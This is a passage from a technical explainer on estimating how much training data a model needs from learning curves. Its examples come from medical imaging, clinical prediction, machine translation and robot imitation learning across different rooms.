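A second test repeated the large training runs 100 times on seven of the tasks, at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images. For six tasks, the 95% range contained nearly every score at all three sizes. For fluid around the lungs, it contained 94% of scores at 10,000 images and 49% at 20,000, while the narrower 80% range contained 9% and 0.1% at the same sizes. These results can't show whether a 95% range is right 95% of the time, because the 100 repeats mostly check the same forecast for each task, and seven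 forecasts from two datasets are too few.

At 20,000 images, removing the priors cut the share of scores inside the range from 100% to 55% for collapsed lung tissue and from 100% to 15% for infiltration. The heart tasks, where scores were already high at small sizes, didn't need the priors. The choice of mean curve mattered even more. With arctan as the mean, the range for infiltration contained none of the scores at any of the three sizes, because the curve flattened too early and at too high a score.

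These pilots also had larger test sets than real pilots do. Harvey and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, which is about 11,000 images for the largest chest X-ray collection. A team with 400 scans that holds back 40 for testing, 10 of them positive, would measure an AUC of 75 with a standard error of about 10 points. A curve fitted to such measurements could produce a forecast that is far off.

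Suppose the target is five points below the ceiling, the exponent is 0.3, and the forecast curve is off by 1.7 points, the median long-range error. The estimated dataset size will be about four times the true requirement if the curve is too low, and 38% of it if the curve is too high.

### Reaching the target on average, or reliably

A hospital that plans from the middle of the forecast range has about an even chance of missing its target. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an average target from an assurance target. For an average target, the team looks for the smallest dataset size at which the mean score over many possible datasets is high enough. For an assurance target, it looks for the size at which a large share of those datasets, usually 80%, would produce a good enough model. A model whose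 results vary a lot from one dataset to the next needs more data to meet the assurance target than a more consistent model with the same average.

Their program, pmsims, simulates patients instead of extrapolating from a pilot study. The user states how many predictors the model will have (such as age or blood pressure), how common the outcome is, and how well the model would do with unlimited data. The program generates artificial patients to match, trains the model many times on samples of different sizes, and searches for the size at which 80% of the trained models reach the target.

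Shamsutdinova and colleagues ran this and other published methods on the same three cases. In the first, 6.3% of patients have the outcome and the model has 10 predictors. An old rule of thumb calls for 10 patients with the outcome per predictor, or about 1,600 patients in total. Across all the methods, estimates for a simple regression model ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Machine learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many on average.

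Much of that spread arises because the methods have different targets. But pmsims and another simulation program, samplesizedev, still gave different sample sizes when both targeted a calibration slope of 0.9 with assurance. (A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme.) For the first case, pmsims gave 3,510 patients and samplesizedev gave 940. The results were closer for the other two cases, where pmsims gave 4,198 and 1,439 and samplesizedev gave 5,047 and 1,857. The two programs simulate different artificial patients, so a team that relies on simulation because it has no pilot data still faces uncertainty, but about the simulation rather than the learning curve.

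### Why human labels set a ceiling

Harvey and colleagues assumed, on expert advice, that no model could score above 95% on the head CT tasks. They list several reasons for a ceiling, including noisy images, wrong labels and clinicians who read the same scan differently. In a simple case, it is easy to calculate how much disagreement between clinicians limits the score.

Suppose clinicians answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are random. A perfect model will match one clinician's labels on only 90% of cases, so its measured accuracy will be 90% however much training data it gets. Two such clinicians will agree with each other on 82% of cases, because they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. The ceiling is therefore higher than the rate at which experts agree, and a model that agrees with a clinician more often than a colleague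 does hasn't necessarily surpassed either of them. In general, if q is each clinician's accuracy and A is their rate of agreement,

A = q² + (1 − q)², so q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

A team can measure A by having two clinicians label the same scans, and then solve for q.

Better labels on the test set raise this ceiling without any more training data. If three of these clinicians label each test case and the majority decides, the labels are right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect model will score 97.2%. Random mistakes in the training labels, by contrast, usually slow the model's learning but tend to average out with enough examples.

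The calculation fails if the mistakes follow a pattern, because a model can learn to copy the clinicians' shared errors and its measured accuracy can then rise above 90%. This is a real possibility for the largest chest X-ray collection in Harvey and colleagues' tests, whose labels came from software that searched the text for disease names.

The insurance office could use the same idea to learn about its error floor, which it could not determine from its pilot curve. Two clerks would enter the same 500 claims. They would rarely make the same mistake on the same claim, so their entries would match on about 92% of claims if each clerk enters 96% correctly, and on about 88% if each enters 94% correctly. The standard error with 500 claims is less than 1.5 points, so the office could probably tell these cases apart after about two weeks of one clerk's time. Using the learning curve to do this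 would have taken roughly 90,000 test claims. Double entry gives only a minimum for the floor, because the model may have limits of its own, but a minimum of 6% would be enough to show that the model cannot reach 95% accuracy measured against a single clerk's entries.

### When the early part of the curve misleads

Every method so far assumes that the curve keeps a similar shape beyond the pilot. Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, used recordings from wearable sensors and smartphones to test how much of a curve a team needs to see. They trained the same network at ten dataset sizes, from 35,000 to 350,000 examples, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the first two sizes, then the first three, and so on.

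On PAMAP2, a dataset of nine people doing 18 activities, the curve through the first two dataset sizes reaches 85% accuracy at about 93,000 examples and an impossible 127% at 350,000. The curve fitted to all ten sizes reaches 85% at about 293,000 examples, more than three times the early estimate, and 87% at 350,000. The fit needed seven of the ten sizes to come within 5% of the final curve. On MotionSense, which has six activities, two sizes were enough to come within 0.5%.

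The number of activities did not reliably predict which datasets would be difficult. One with 33 activities settled after three sizes, while one with four phone positions needed seven. The sizes are also hard to convert into hours of recording. Kruzel and Klein describe their examples as one-second windows, but the smallest dataset's 1.8 hours would give only about 13,000 windows, so the counts probably refer to single sensor readings.

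### The Learning Curve Database

The PAMAP2 curve is steep at first but otherwise ordinary. Finding out how common stranger shapes are requires a large collection of curves. For *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) trained 20 standard classification algorithms on 246 datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories. They started with 16 training examples, increased the number by a factor of about 1.4 at each step, and repeated each measurement on 25 different splits of the data.

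They fitted formulas to the early part of each curve and used them to predict the rest. Formulas with four constants did significantly better than the usual power laws, logarithms and exponentials with two or three. MMF4, a growth curve that can start slowly, speed up and then level off, did best overall, with the similar WBL4 close behind. They advise caution about this ranking because they had trouble with some of the fits. Formulas with four constants also need more measurements than the power law, and Figueroa and colleagues needed at least five measurements to fit that.

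Mohr and colleagues concluded that most learning curves are largely well-behaved, meaning that error keeps falling as data grows, but more and more slowly. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this again in *LCDB 1.1*, using 32 algorithms, 265 datasets and four times as many training sizes. They compared every pair of sizes on a curve instead of only neighbouring ones, and counted a violation only if it was statistically significant. They found that about 15% of the curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the earlier estimate.

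On 72 carefully chosen datasets, Yan and colleagues found that error rose significantly at some point on 11% of the learning curves, and that improvement sped up where it should have slowed on 10%. Some curves did both. On about 7% of the curves, error rose and did not recover by the largest training set size measured, and on about 4% it peaked and then fell again.

The share of irregular curves varied widely by algorithm. It was 1.5% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. It was 28% for a basic neural network, 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, and 74% for TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Rescaling the inputs seldom helped, and nearly every dataset produced some irregular curves.

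The error of linear discriminant analysis tends to peak when the number of training examples is close to the number of input features. Linear regression has the same kind of peak, and its error has an exact formula, so it can show what someone would forecast from the early part of such a curve. Suppose there are 100 independent features, and the answer is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weighted sum has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, which is the error floor. When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the program picks the set with the smallest weights.

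| Training examples | 20 | 50 | 80 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 3.03 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Increasing the number of examples from 80 to 200 would cut the error to a third, but a team whose pilot covered 20 to 80 examples would conclude that extra data had started to hurt, and might cancel the project. A team whose pilot covered 110 and 150 examples would instead underestimate how much data it needed. Reaching an error of 0.30 takes about 600 examples, but a power law without a floor through those two points has an exponent of about 4.5 and reaches that error at about 185.

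Some of the peaks in the database come from how the training data is split into batches. Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples, and if the training set is slightly larger than a multiple of the batch size, the last batch may contain a single example. Yan and colleagues traced most of the basic network's peaks to this, and the peaks disappeared when they standardised the inputs. A pilot with a training set of such a size could therefore show a jump in error caused by the last batch rather than by the amount of data.

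Irregular curves are harder to fit even with all the measurements available. The typical squared error of a four-constant power law was more than ten times as large on curves where error rose as on the others, so the typical gap between fitted and measured values was about three times as large.

These results may overstate the problem for a team that tunes its model, because Yan and colleagues used the algorithms' default settings and did not establish whether tuning would remove the irregularities. Their datasets are also very different from recordings of people at work, although at least one robot's success rate has fallen as its trainers added demonstrations.

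Learning curves in the database also cross, so the algorithm that does best on a small sample may not do best on a large one. Yan and colleagues tested a common method that starts many algorithms on little data and drops the worst at each step. It nearly always chose the best or second-best algorithm when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently. A team that uses its pilot both to choose a model and to forecast how much data it needs may therefore choose the wrong model.

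## Machine translation: how better training methods changed the data requirement

Professional translators produce the data that behaviour cloning needs, because their work pairs each sentence they read with the one they wrote. Researchers have collected many millions of these *sentence pairs*, also called *parallel text*, for the major languages, so they can measure learning curves across dataset sizes that differ by a factor of a thousand. Since 2012, the field has also moved from statistical systems to neural networks and then to fine-tuned language models, so the same task has several very different learning curves.

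Most of these curves use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Even a good translation rarely scores 100, because two good translators rarely choose the same words.

### Forecasts for a single system

In *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation*, Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues (2012) wanted to predict how many sentences a business would have to pay translators for. They trained Moses, a statistical program that learns phrase translations and combines the most probable ones, on 30 combinations of language pair and subject matter, at 14 dataset sizes each. Testing on several test sets gave them 96 learning curves. They compared six formulas for these curves and chose a power law with a ceiling because it has only three constants to estimate, although a formula with four extrapolated slightly better.

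They then fitted the power law to small pilots and compared its forecasts with the full curves. They also tried forecasting without a pilot, from statistics such as how varied the vocabulary is, using what they had learned from other language pairs and subjects.

| What the forecast used | Typical error at 75,000 pairs (BLEU points) | Typical error at 500,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics only | 6.0 | 5.3 to 6.2 |
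| Pilot of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Pilot of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pairs | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Pilot of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pairs | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| The same four sizes plus text statistics | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The third and fourth rows use the same 20,000 pairs, but another round of training on 1,000 of them nearly halved the error. The fourth measurement keeps the curve from simply fitting the noise in the other three.

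The extrapolated curves tended to overestimate the score at large sizes, so a business that relied on them would have ordered too few translations. The test also somewhat favored the power law, because Kolachina and colleagues measured error against a power law fitted to each complete curve rather than against the raw scores, which can vary by about a point between tuning runs.

They left nearly all of Moses's settings at their defaults, which they called a necessary simplification, so every forecast was for Moses with those settings.

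### A crossing point that moved

Five years later, the main question was when to replace systems like Moses with neural networks. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) trained both kinds of system on English–Spanish text, starting with 385.7 million English words and halving the amount ten times.

| English words | Neural system (BLEU) | Statistical system (BLEU) |
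|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The curves crossed at about 15 million words. With the smallest dataset, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the input. For example, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural translation could not produce usable translations when trained on a few million words or less.

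The statistical column shows roughly how much Kolachina and colleagues' errors would affect an estimate of the data required. The system gained about 0.9 points per doubling of the data over its last four doublings. At that rate, an error of 1.4 points makes the estimate wrong by a factor of nearly three, and an error of 4.2 points makes it wrong by a factor of more than 20.

In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) suspected that the crossing point depended more on the settings than on neural networks themselves. Koehn and Knowles had used settings typical of large datasets for every dataset size. Sennrich and Zhang took 159,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks, about 3.2 million English words, and halved them repeatedly down to 5,000 pairs, or 100,000 words. They started with settings close to those of Koehn and Knowles and changed them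 step by step, without adding data.

| System | BLEU with 100,000 words | BLEU with 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, 2017 settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + newer network design and mild dropout | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + vocabulary cut from 14,000 to 2,000 word pieces | 12.1 | not tested |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavy dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + learning rate, depth and other settings | 16.6 | 32.8 |

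The vocabulary change gave one of the largest gains. A neural translator splits words into pieces, and if its vocabulary of pieces is large, many of them appear only a few times in 5,000 sentences, too rarely for the network to learn them. A smaller vocabulary has shorter pieces, which recur more often. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training, and the heavy version also hides whole words, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small dataset. Most of these techniques had already been published when Koehn and Knowles ran their comparison.

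With the final settings, the neural system beat the statistical one at every size, including 100,000 words. So the crossing point fell from about 15 million words to 100,000 or fewer, a factor of at least 150. That figure mixes two language pairs and two kinds of text, however. On the German data alone, the 2017 settings were still behind at 3.2 million words and the new ones were ahead at 100,000, which gives a safer minimum of 32. (Sennrich and Zhang put the 2017 crossing at more than 100 million words. They were probably thinking of a stronger statistical system in the same experiment, which had an extra two billion words of Spanish to learn from.)

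The saving is smaller if the goal is a fixed score. The 2017 settings needed 3.2 million words to reach 25.7. A straight line between the new system's two scores, with dataset size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 25.7 at about 700,000 words, which is a reduction by a factor of roughly five. Learning curves usually flatten, so the new system probably needs fewer words than this estimate.

Sennrich and Zhang's improvement was not limited to the dataset they tuned on. When they applied the same settings to 94,000 Korean–English pairs without further tuning, the neural system scored 10.4, against 6.6 for the statistical system and 2.9 for the 2017 settings. But all of these scores are too poor for practical use, as is the 16.6 scored by the German system trained on 100,000 words, which translated the word for "conquered" as "doing".

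The new curve isn't the best attainable one either. The last round of tuning helped at 100,000 words but lowered the score by 0.8 points at 3.2 million, and Sennrich and Zhang kept it at all sizes for simplicity.

### Language models that needed less, then got worse

By 2023 a team could start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text in many languages. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two such models, LLaMA-2 and MPT, each with seven billion parameters, to translate English into Russian, using datasets of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 5 million and 20 million sentence pairs. They measured both BLEU and COMET, a neural network's estimate of how people would rate the translation. In a comparison of 20 such measures, COMET ranked second and BLEU 19th in agreement with human ratings.

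LLaMA-2's COMET score peaked at 10,000 to 100,000 pairs and then fell, while its BLEU score went on rising. MPT, which was weaker in Russian to begin with, kept improving as the data increased. With 20 million pairs, the two models performed about equally well.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that training on a very large number of pairs makes the model lose what it learned in pretraining. To check this, they trained a model with LLaMA-2's architecture from random starting weights on the 20 million pairs, and it reached about the same score as the pretrained model. They attribute the rise in BLEU to the similarity between the training and test text, which helps a model choose the same words as the human translator.

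The explanation is plausible, but more data also meant more training. They report three passes over the data for MPT, and at that number 10,000 pairs produce about 120 weight updates while 20 million produce about 234,000. They kept the best version of each model but checked only after every tenth of a run, so in the largest run the first check came after 6 million examples. If LLaMA-2 peaked before then, they would have missed it. A team with 20 million pairs might well have done better by using them differently.

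Xu and colleagues used the result to design a training method called ALMA. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on ordinary text in six languages, with no translations, and then on 58,000 human-written translation pairs between English and five other languages. The seven-billion-parameter version averaged a COMET score of 86.5 when translating out of English, compared with 85.0 for NLLB, a specialised translation model with 54 billion parameters. BigTranslate, an older language model fine-tuned on 300 million pairs, scored 70.9, although it had started from a weaker model.

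Icelandic shows how much the ordinary text mattered. The training data included only 2,009 Icelandic pairs.

| Training for English to Icelandic | COMET |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8 |
| Human-written pairs only | 45.8 |
| 10,000 machine-filtered pairs per direction only | 51.4 |
| Ordinary text only | 83.7 |
| Ordinary text, then human-written pairs | 85.5 |

If a team had trained without the ordinary text and plotted Icelandic translation quality against the number of translation pairs, it would have seen a low, nearly flat curve and concluded that it needed an enormous number of translations.

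Adding sentence pairs could raise or lower the translation score, depending on their source. After training on ordinary text, with no sentence pairs, LLaMA-2 averaged 84.7 when translating out of English. Adding 10,000 randomly chosen pairs per direction lowered this to 83.2, and adding filtered pairs lowered it to 84.0; only the human-written pairs raised it.

### How much parallel text current models need

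In *Back-Translation Still Matters* (October 2026), Bathla, Singla and Singla tested whether back-translation, a method older than language models, still helps such models translate languages with little parallel text. They started from a three-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and used 40,000 untranslated sentences in each language in addition to sentence pairs. In back-translation, the model translates an Odia sentence into English, then trains on turning that English back into the original Odia. A person wrote every sentence the model learns to produce, so the model's own mistakes appear only in the input.

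These are the results for English into Odia, an Indian language, on XCOMET-XXL, a newer relative of COMET.

| Sentence pairs | Fine-tuning on pairs only | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| 100 | not tested | 57.7 |
| 1,000 | 42.1 | 66.3 |
| 10,000 | 64.3 | 72.0 |

How much back-translation reduces the data requirement depends on the translation direction and the test sentences. By interpolation in the middle column, the plain recipe would need about 5,000 pairs to match what back-translation achieved with 100, a 50-fold reduction. For Odia into English, the same calculation gives about 1,200 pairs, a 12-fold reduction. On a more general set of test sentences, back-translation with 100 pairs did worse into English than the plain recipe with 1,000.

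The pairs are still necessary, as the first row shows. The quality of the untranslated sentences also matters. When Bathla and colleagues replaced them with text from the web or another collection, the score with 1,000 pairs fell from 66.3 to between 51.8 and 62.2. A slower search for better machine translations during training raised the 1,000-pair score to 72.6, well above the plain recipe's score with 10,000 pairs. Three people who ranked translations without knowing which method produced them also preferred back-translation with 1,000 pairs to the plain recipe with 10,000, for both Odia and Sanskrit.

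The human check was useful because XCOMET-XXL does not verify which language a translation is in. In another experiment, a model trained on its own translations collapsed, and 99% of its "Odia" outputs contained no Odia script. XCOMET-XXL still gave such outputs scores of up to 42.3, about the same as a model trained on 1,000 real pairs.

Some of the parallel text that current models need is already in their pretraining data. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) removed all documents containing two languages from the pretraining text, and average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents with parallel translations raised it to 20.2. A model that needs little parallel text for fine-tuning may therefore have needed much more during pretraining. Researchers have tried to write formulas for this tradeoff, which the section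 on robot models pretrained on human activity describes. It also matters when the model sees the parallel text. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received its parallel text at the start of pretraining learned to translate, then lost the ability completely as training continued on other text.

Different parts of a task may also need different amounts of data. Simultaneous interpreters must decide when to wait for more words and when to speak. *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline* (2025) reports that when a language model was trained to do this, translation quality rose quickly up to about 10,000 examples, while the model kept refining its timing up to 100,000. If timing mattered to its users, a team that tracked only translation quality (BLEU) would have stopped collecting data too early.

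### What a learning curve measures

A learning curve depends on both the training recipe and the supply of data, and changing either one gives a new curve with a new data requirement. A steep or flat curve therefore doesn't show by itself how hard the task is. The curve for German translation changed between 2017 and 2019, even though German didn't become easier to translate.

The number of examples required also depends on which examples are chosen. In *Get away with less* (2026), an English–Hindi model trained on 800,000 sentence pairs, selected for structural complexity, translated about as well as one trained on the full dataset of 1.8 million.

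The insurance office's estimate of 15,000 recordings, which assumes an error floor of zero, applies to its present recipe. Suppose a better recipe cut the error by a third at every dataset size, so that the pilot results were 27% and 20% instead of 40% and 30%. The exponent would stay the same, but the requirement would fall to about 5,600 recordings. That would save one clerk about five months of recording, so the office should probably spend some time on the recipe before it budgets for data. A recipe can also be so unsuitable that more data never helps, as happened with one method of fine-tuning a robot model in a later case.

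Forecasting across a change of training recipe is harder, but there has been some progress. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, 2025) used Gaussian processes to learn from several related learning curves at once. They predicted the last nine points of a large translation model's curve from its early points and the complete curves of two smaller models, and did so more accurately than the usual fitted formulas. This saves computing time but no translation work, because the smaller models had already trained on all the data. They also predicted whole curves for held-out language pairs from the curves of pairs that shared a language with them, more accurately than a simple average of those related curves. That is closer to what a team needs before it hires translators, but it still requires a collection of curves made with the same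 recipe.

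## Robots in unfamiliar rooms: counting settings instead of demonstrations

A robotics team has to decide whether to count demonstrations or the settings they come from. A hundred demonstrations from one kitchen make as large a dataset as one demonstration from each of a hundred kitchens, but a robot trained on the one-kitchen dataset will probably do much worse in a new kitchen.

Controlled studies of data scaling in robotics are still rare, according to *Physical AI*. For one of the largest, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and trained a separate model for each task. They tested the models in more than 15,000 trials on a real robot, always in places or with objects that were not in the training data.

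### Varying rooms, objects and demonstrations separately

The demonstrators did the tasks with a hand-held gripper that had a camera attached. Software worked out the gripper's movements from the video, so recording didn't require a robot and the demonstrators could easily move between rooms. The software works poorly with blank walls and dark areas, and about 10% of the recordings were unusable.

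Lin and colleagues concentrated on two tasks. In the pouring task, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it into a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the mouse task, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad, facing forward. They ran three experiments on each task, with about 120 demonstrations of every combination of room and objects:

- **Objects:** 32 sets of objects in one room, with tests on eight new sets in that room.
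- **Rooms:** the same objects in 32 places, with tests in eight new places.
- **Both:** 32 places, each with its own objects, and tests in eight new places with new objects.

Each experiment compared 21 models. They were trained on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, with anywhere from 1 in 32 to all of the demonstrations from each one. Each model was tested in 40 trials.

The researchers scored each trial by awarding up to three points for each step of the task and dividing the total by the maximum. A robot that always grasps the bottle cleanly but gets no further scores 0.33, while one that never moves towards the bottle scores 0, though both have a success rate of zero. Success rates would have hidden most of the progress at small dataset sizes. The researchers also considered using the error in single predicted actions, but it often didn't match how well the robot did, a problem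 that the section on games and driving explains. They shuffled the models so that the testers didn't know which one they were watching.

### Scores followed the number of rooms and objects

Lin and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor to the *shortfall*, which is 1 minus the score:

shortfall = a·m^(−b)

Here m is the number of objects, places, or places with their own objects, and not the number of demonstrations.

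| What varied | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse | Increase in m that halves the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.703 | 0.697 | 2.7 times for both tasks |
| Rooms | 0.844 | 0.466 | 2.3 times (pouring), 4.4 times (mouse) |
| Both | 0.579 | 0.683 | 3.3 times (pouring), 2.8 times (mouse) |

The fits are good but not perfect, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in size on logarithmic axes.

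The scores followed no such law as the number of demonstrations grew. In a further experiment with 16 places and four sets of objects in each, the pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, and was 0.73 with 6,400. The mouse score rose from 0.29 to 0.63 between 64 and 400 demonstrations, and was still 0.63 with 6,400. Both scores leveled off at least 0.2 below a perfect score, but this apparent error floor depends on how many places the data covers. In the experiment that varied both places and objects, the mouse score with all the demonstrations was 0.56 for eight places, 0.79 for 16 and 0.92 for 32.

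The level at which extra demonstrations stopped helping was about 400 for eight places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, which is 50 per place each time. The likely reason is familiar from surveys. If a pollster interviews K people in each of M towns, the variance of the average is

variance = T/M + P/(M·K)

where T is the variance between towns and P is the variance between people in the same town. Interviewing more people in the same towns shrinks only the second term. A trained model is not an average, but demonstrations from one room similarly share its lighting, table and clutter, and the hundredth adds little that the fiftieth did not.

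### The same budget in 4 rooms and in 32

A team that can collect about 450 demonstrations could record about 110 in each of four rooms or 14 in each of 32, with different objects in every room. Lin and colleagues' raw scores cover both options, as well as a smaller total of about 110 demonstrations.

| Rooms | Pouring, 110 demonstrations | Pouring, 450 | Mouse, 110 demonstrations | Mouse, 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
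| 1 | 0.05 | – | 0.13 | – |
| 2 | 0.18 | – | 0.16 | – |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Collecting 450 demonstrations in 32 rooms instead of four raised the pouring score from 0.59 to 0.77 and more than doubled the mouse score. Training on half of the four-room data gave scores within 0.01 of those in the table, so the last 55 or so demonstrations in each room added almost nothing to the scores.

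Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations across too many rooms can lower performance. With only 110 demonstrations, the pouring score peaked at eight rooms and was lower with 32, where each room contributed three or four recordings. Lin and colleagues consider results from so few demonstrations unstable, so the exact peak isn't very informative.

They also tested whether a team should record several sets of objects in each room. Using four sets instead of one, with four times as many demonstrations, raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36 with one room but made no real difference with 16 rooms (0.74 and 0.73). They therefore recommend using as many rooms as possible, with one new set of objects in each. Setting up in a new room takes time, so a team whose rooms are far apart might sensibly choose fewer.

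### Forecasts from the curves

Lin and colleagues used their curve to forecast that scoring 0.99 on the mouse task in new places would take demonstrations from 1,191 places, each with its own objects. They have not tested this forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The measured shortfall doesn't follow a single power law. Going from one place to two cut it by 2%, while going from 16 to 32 cut it by 62%. The power law fitted to all six measurements misses this bend, and at one place it gives a shortfall of 1.26, although the maximum is 1. A power law fitted to only the last three measurements reaches 0.99 at about 175 places. The forecast also assumes no error floor, because six measurements were too few to estimate one. If the floor is above 0.01, no number of places will be enough. At 50 demonstrations per place, the fit to all six measurements implies about 60,000 demonstrations,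 and the fit to the last three implies about 9,000.

The same scores can show how well a smaller pilot would have done. Suppose a team had measured only one, two, four and eight places, fitted the power law, and estimated how many places it would need to match the score measured with 32. The estimate would have been about 61 for pouring, nearly twice the true number, and about 1,400 for the mouse task, or 44 times the true number. The fitted curves predicted the scores at 32 places much more closely, giving 0.83 for pouring and 0.71 for the mouse task, against measured scores of 0.88 and 0.92.

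### A rule tested on two new tasks

The more useful forecast was that 32 places with 50 demonstrations each are generally enough. Lin and colleagues applied this rule to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding and 90% at unplugging.

The result is impressive, but the researchers took an amount of data that had worked on two tasks and used it on two others of similar difficulty. This does not test whether fitting a curve and solving it can predict a data requirement. About 90% success took no more than 1,600 demonstrations, but 800 might have been enough too, and the researchers did not measure the learning curves for the new tasks that would show this. With 40 trials per task, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about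 75% to 95%. Results also varied between rooms, from 60% to 100% on each task, so a team that tested in only two or three rooms could easily have got a misleading average.

The rule is also specific to one training recipe. The models behind it all used a large image network pretrained on general photographs. On the pouring task, with half of the demonstrations from 32 places, that network scored 0.90, while the smallest version of it scored 0.66 and a large one with random starting weights scored 0.03. Lin and colleagues expect that more dexterous tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place. The next section covers how precision affects the requirement.

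### Other evidence on what to count

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), which predates most of this evidence, reviewed 327 papers on robots and large pretrained models. Only 13% measured performance at more than one scale, and many of those used only two or three. Across 131 fits, the average data exponent was 0.276. It was 0.389 when the test conditions were familiar to the robot and 0.155 when they were not, so halving the error takes about six times as much data in familiar conditions and nearly 90 times as much in unfamiliar ones.

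Lin and colleagues' exponents, between 0.47 and 0.84, look far better than the review's. The difference may largely come from the unit counted, which in the review was mostly demonstrations. But the two sets aren't directly comparable, because the review's fits used success rates and included an error floor.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a largely different group, have since repeated the mouse experiment with other equipment. In *RoboPocket*, they collected 1,600 demonstrations in 32 places, with two sets of objects in each place and 25 demonstrations per set. The shortfall again followed a rough power law in the number of combinations of place and object set, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.88, although they tested in only three new places. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated cup stacking. With 1,000 demonstrations in total, success in 100 unseen scenes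 kept rising as the number of training scenes increased from 10 to 1,000. When demonstrations were added in the same scenes, performance reached a plateau, and corrections recorded after the robot's failures then raised it further.

When a robot has to pick out a particular kind of object, such as a named drink on a shelf, the number of object types may matter more than the number of rooms. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) extends Lin and colleagues' framework to count object types.

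### Human and machine-generated demonstrations

A team can also try to avoid recording demonstrations by generating them with a program. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, compared recorded and generated demonstrations on a simulated task in which a robot fits a square nut over a peg. The generated demonstrations came from MimicGen, which adapts human demonstrations to new starting positions. Wang's model finds similar moments in its stored demonstrations, averages the movements that followed, and corrects the result with a small network.

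| Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 generated | 39.7% |
| 200 generated | 50.2% |
| 500 generated | 57.1% |
| 950 generated | 62.3% |
| 200 human | 82.3% |

All five results come from the same 300 starting positions. The success rate with generated data rose by about seven points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. If that trend had continued, about 7,000 generated demonstrations would have matched the 200 human ones. Wang then generated another 950 and trained on all 1,900, but the success rate did not improve. The new batch covered the same starting positions as the old one and was slightly worse when used alone.

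In this case, one generated demonstration was worth much less than one human demonstration, and steady improvement stopped at the next doubling. These results come from a single simulated task and an unusual type of model, so the ratio will probably be different elsewhere.

The value of human demonstrations also depends on who records them. On the same task, Wang trained on 270 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill and got a success rate of 51.6%. Using only the 90 from the two better operators raised it to 63.2%. If the weaker operators had recorded later, this team's learning curve could have sloped downwards for that reason alone.

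### What a pilot in one room can reveal

A pilot in one room can show whether the training recipe works for the task and support a forecast for that room. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, models trained with 32 sets of objects in one room scored 0.94 and 0.93 there with new objects, and the curve towards those scores was fairly smooth. Such a pilot may be all that a factory with one workstation needs.

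Forecasting performance in other rooms requires a curve of score against the number of rooms recorded, and a pilot in one room gives only one point on it. That point can be very low, like the scores of 0.05 and 0.13 in the first row of the budget table. Recording more demonstrations in the same room doesn't help, and neither does a confidence interval, because it describes variation between recordings in that room, not between rooms. A robot could have a high score, a learning curve that has flattened and a narrow interval in the pilot room and still fail in other rooms.

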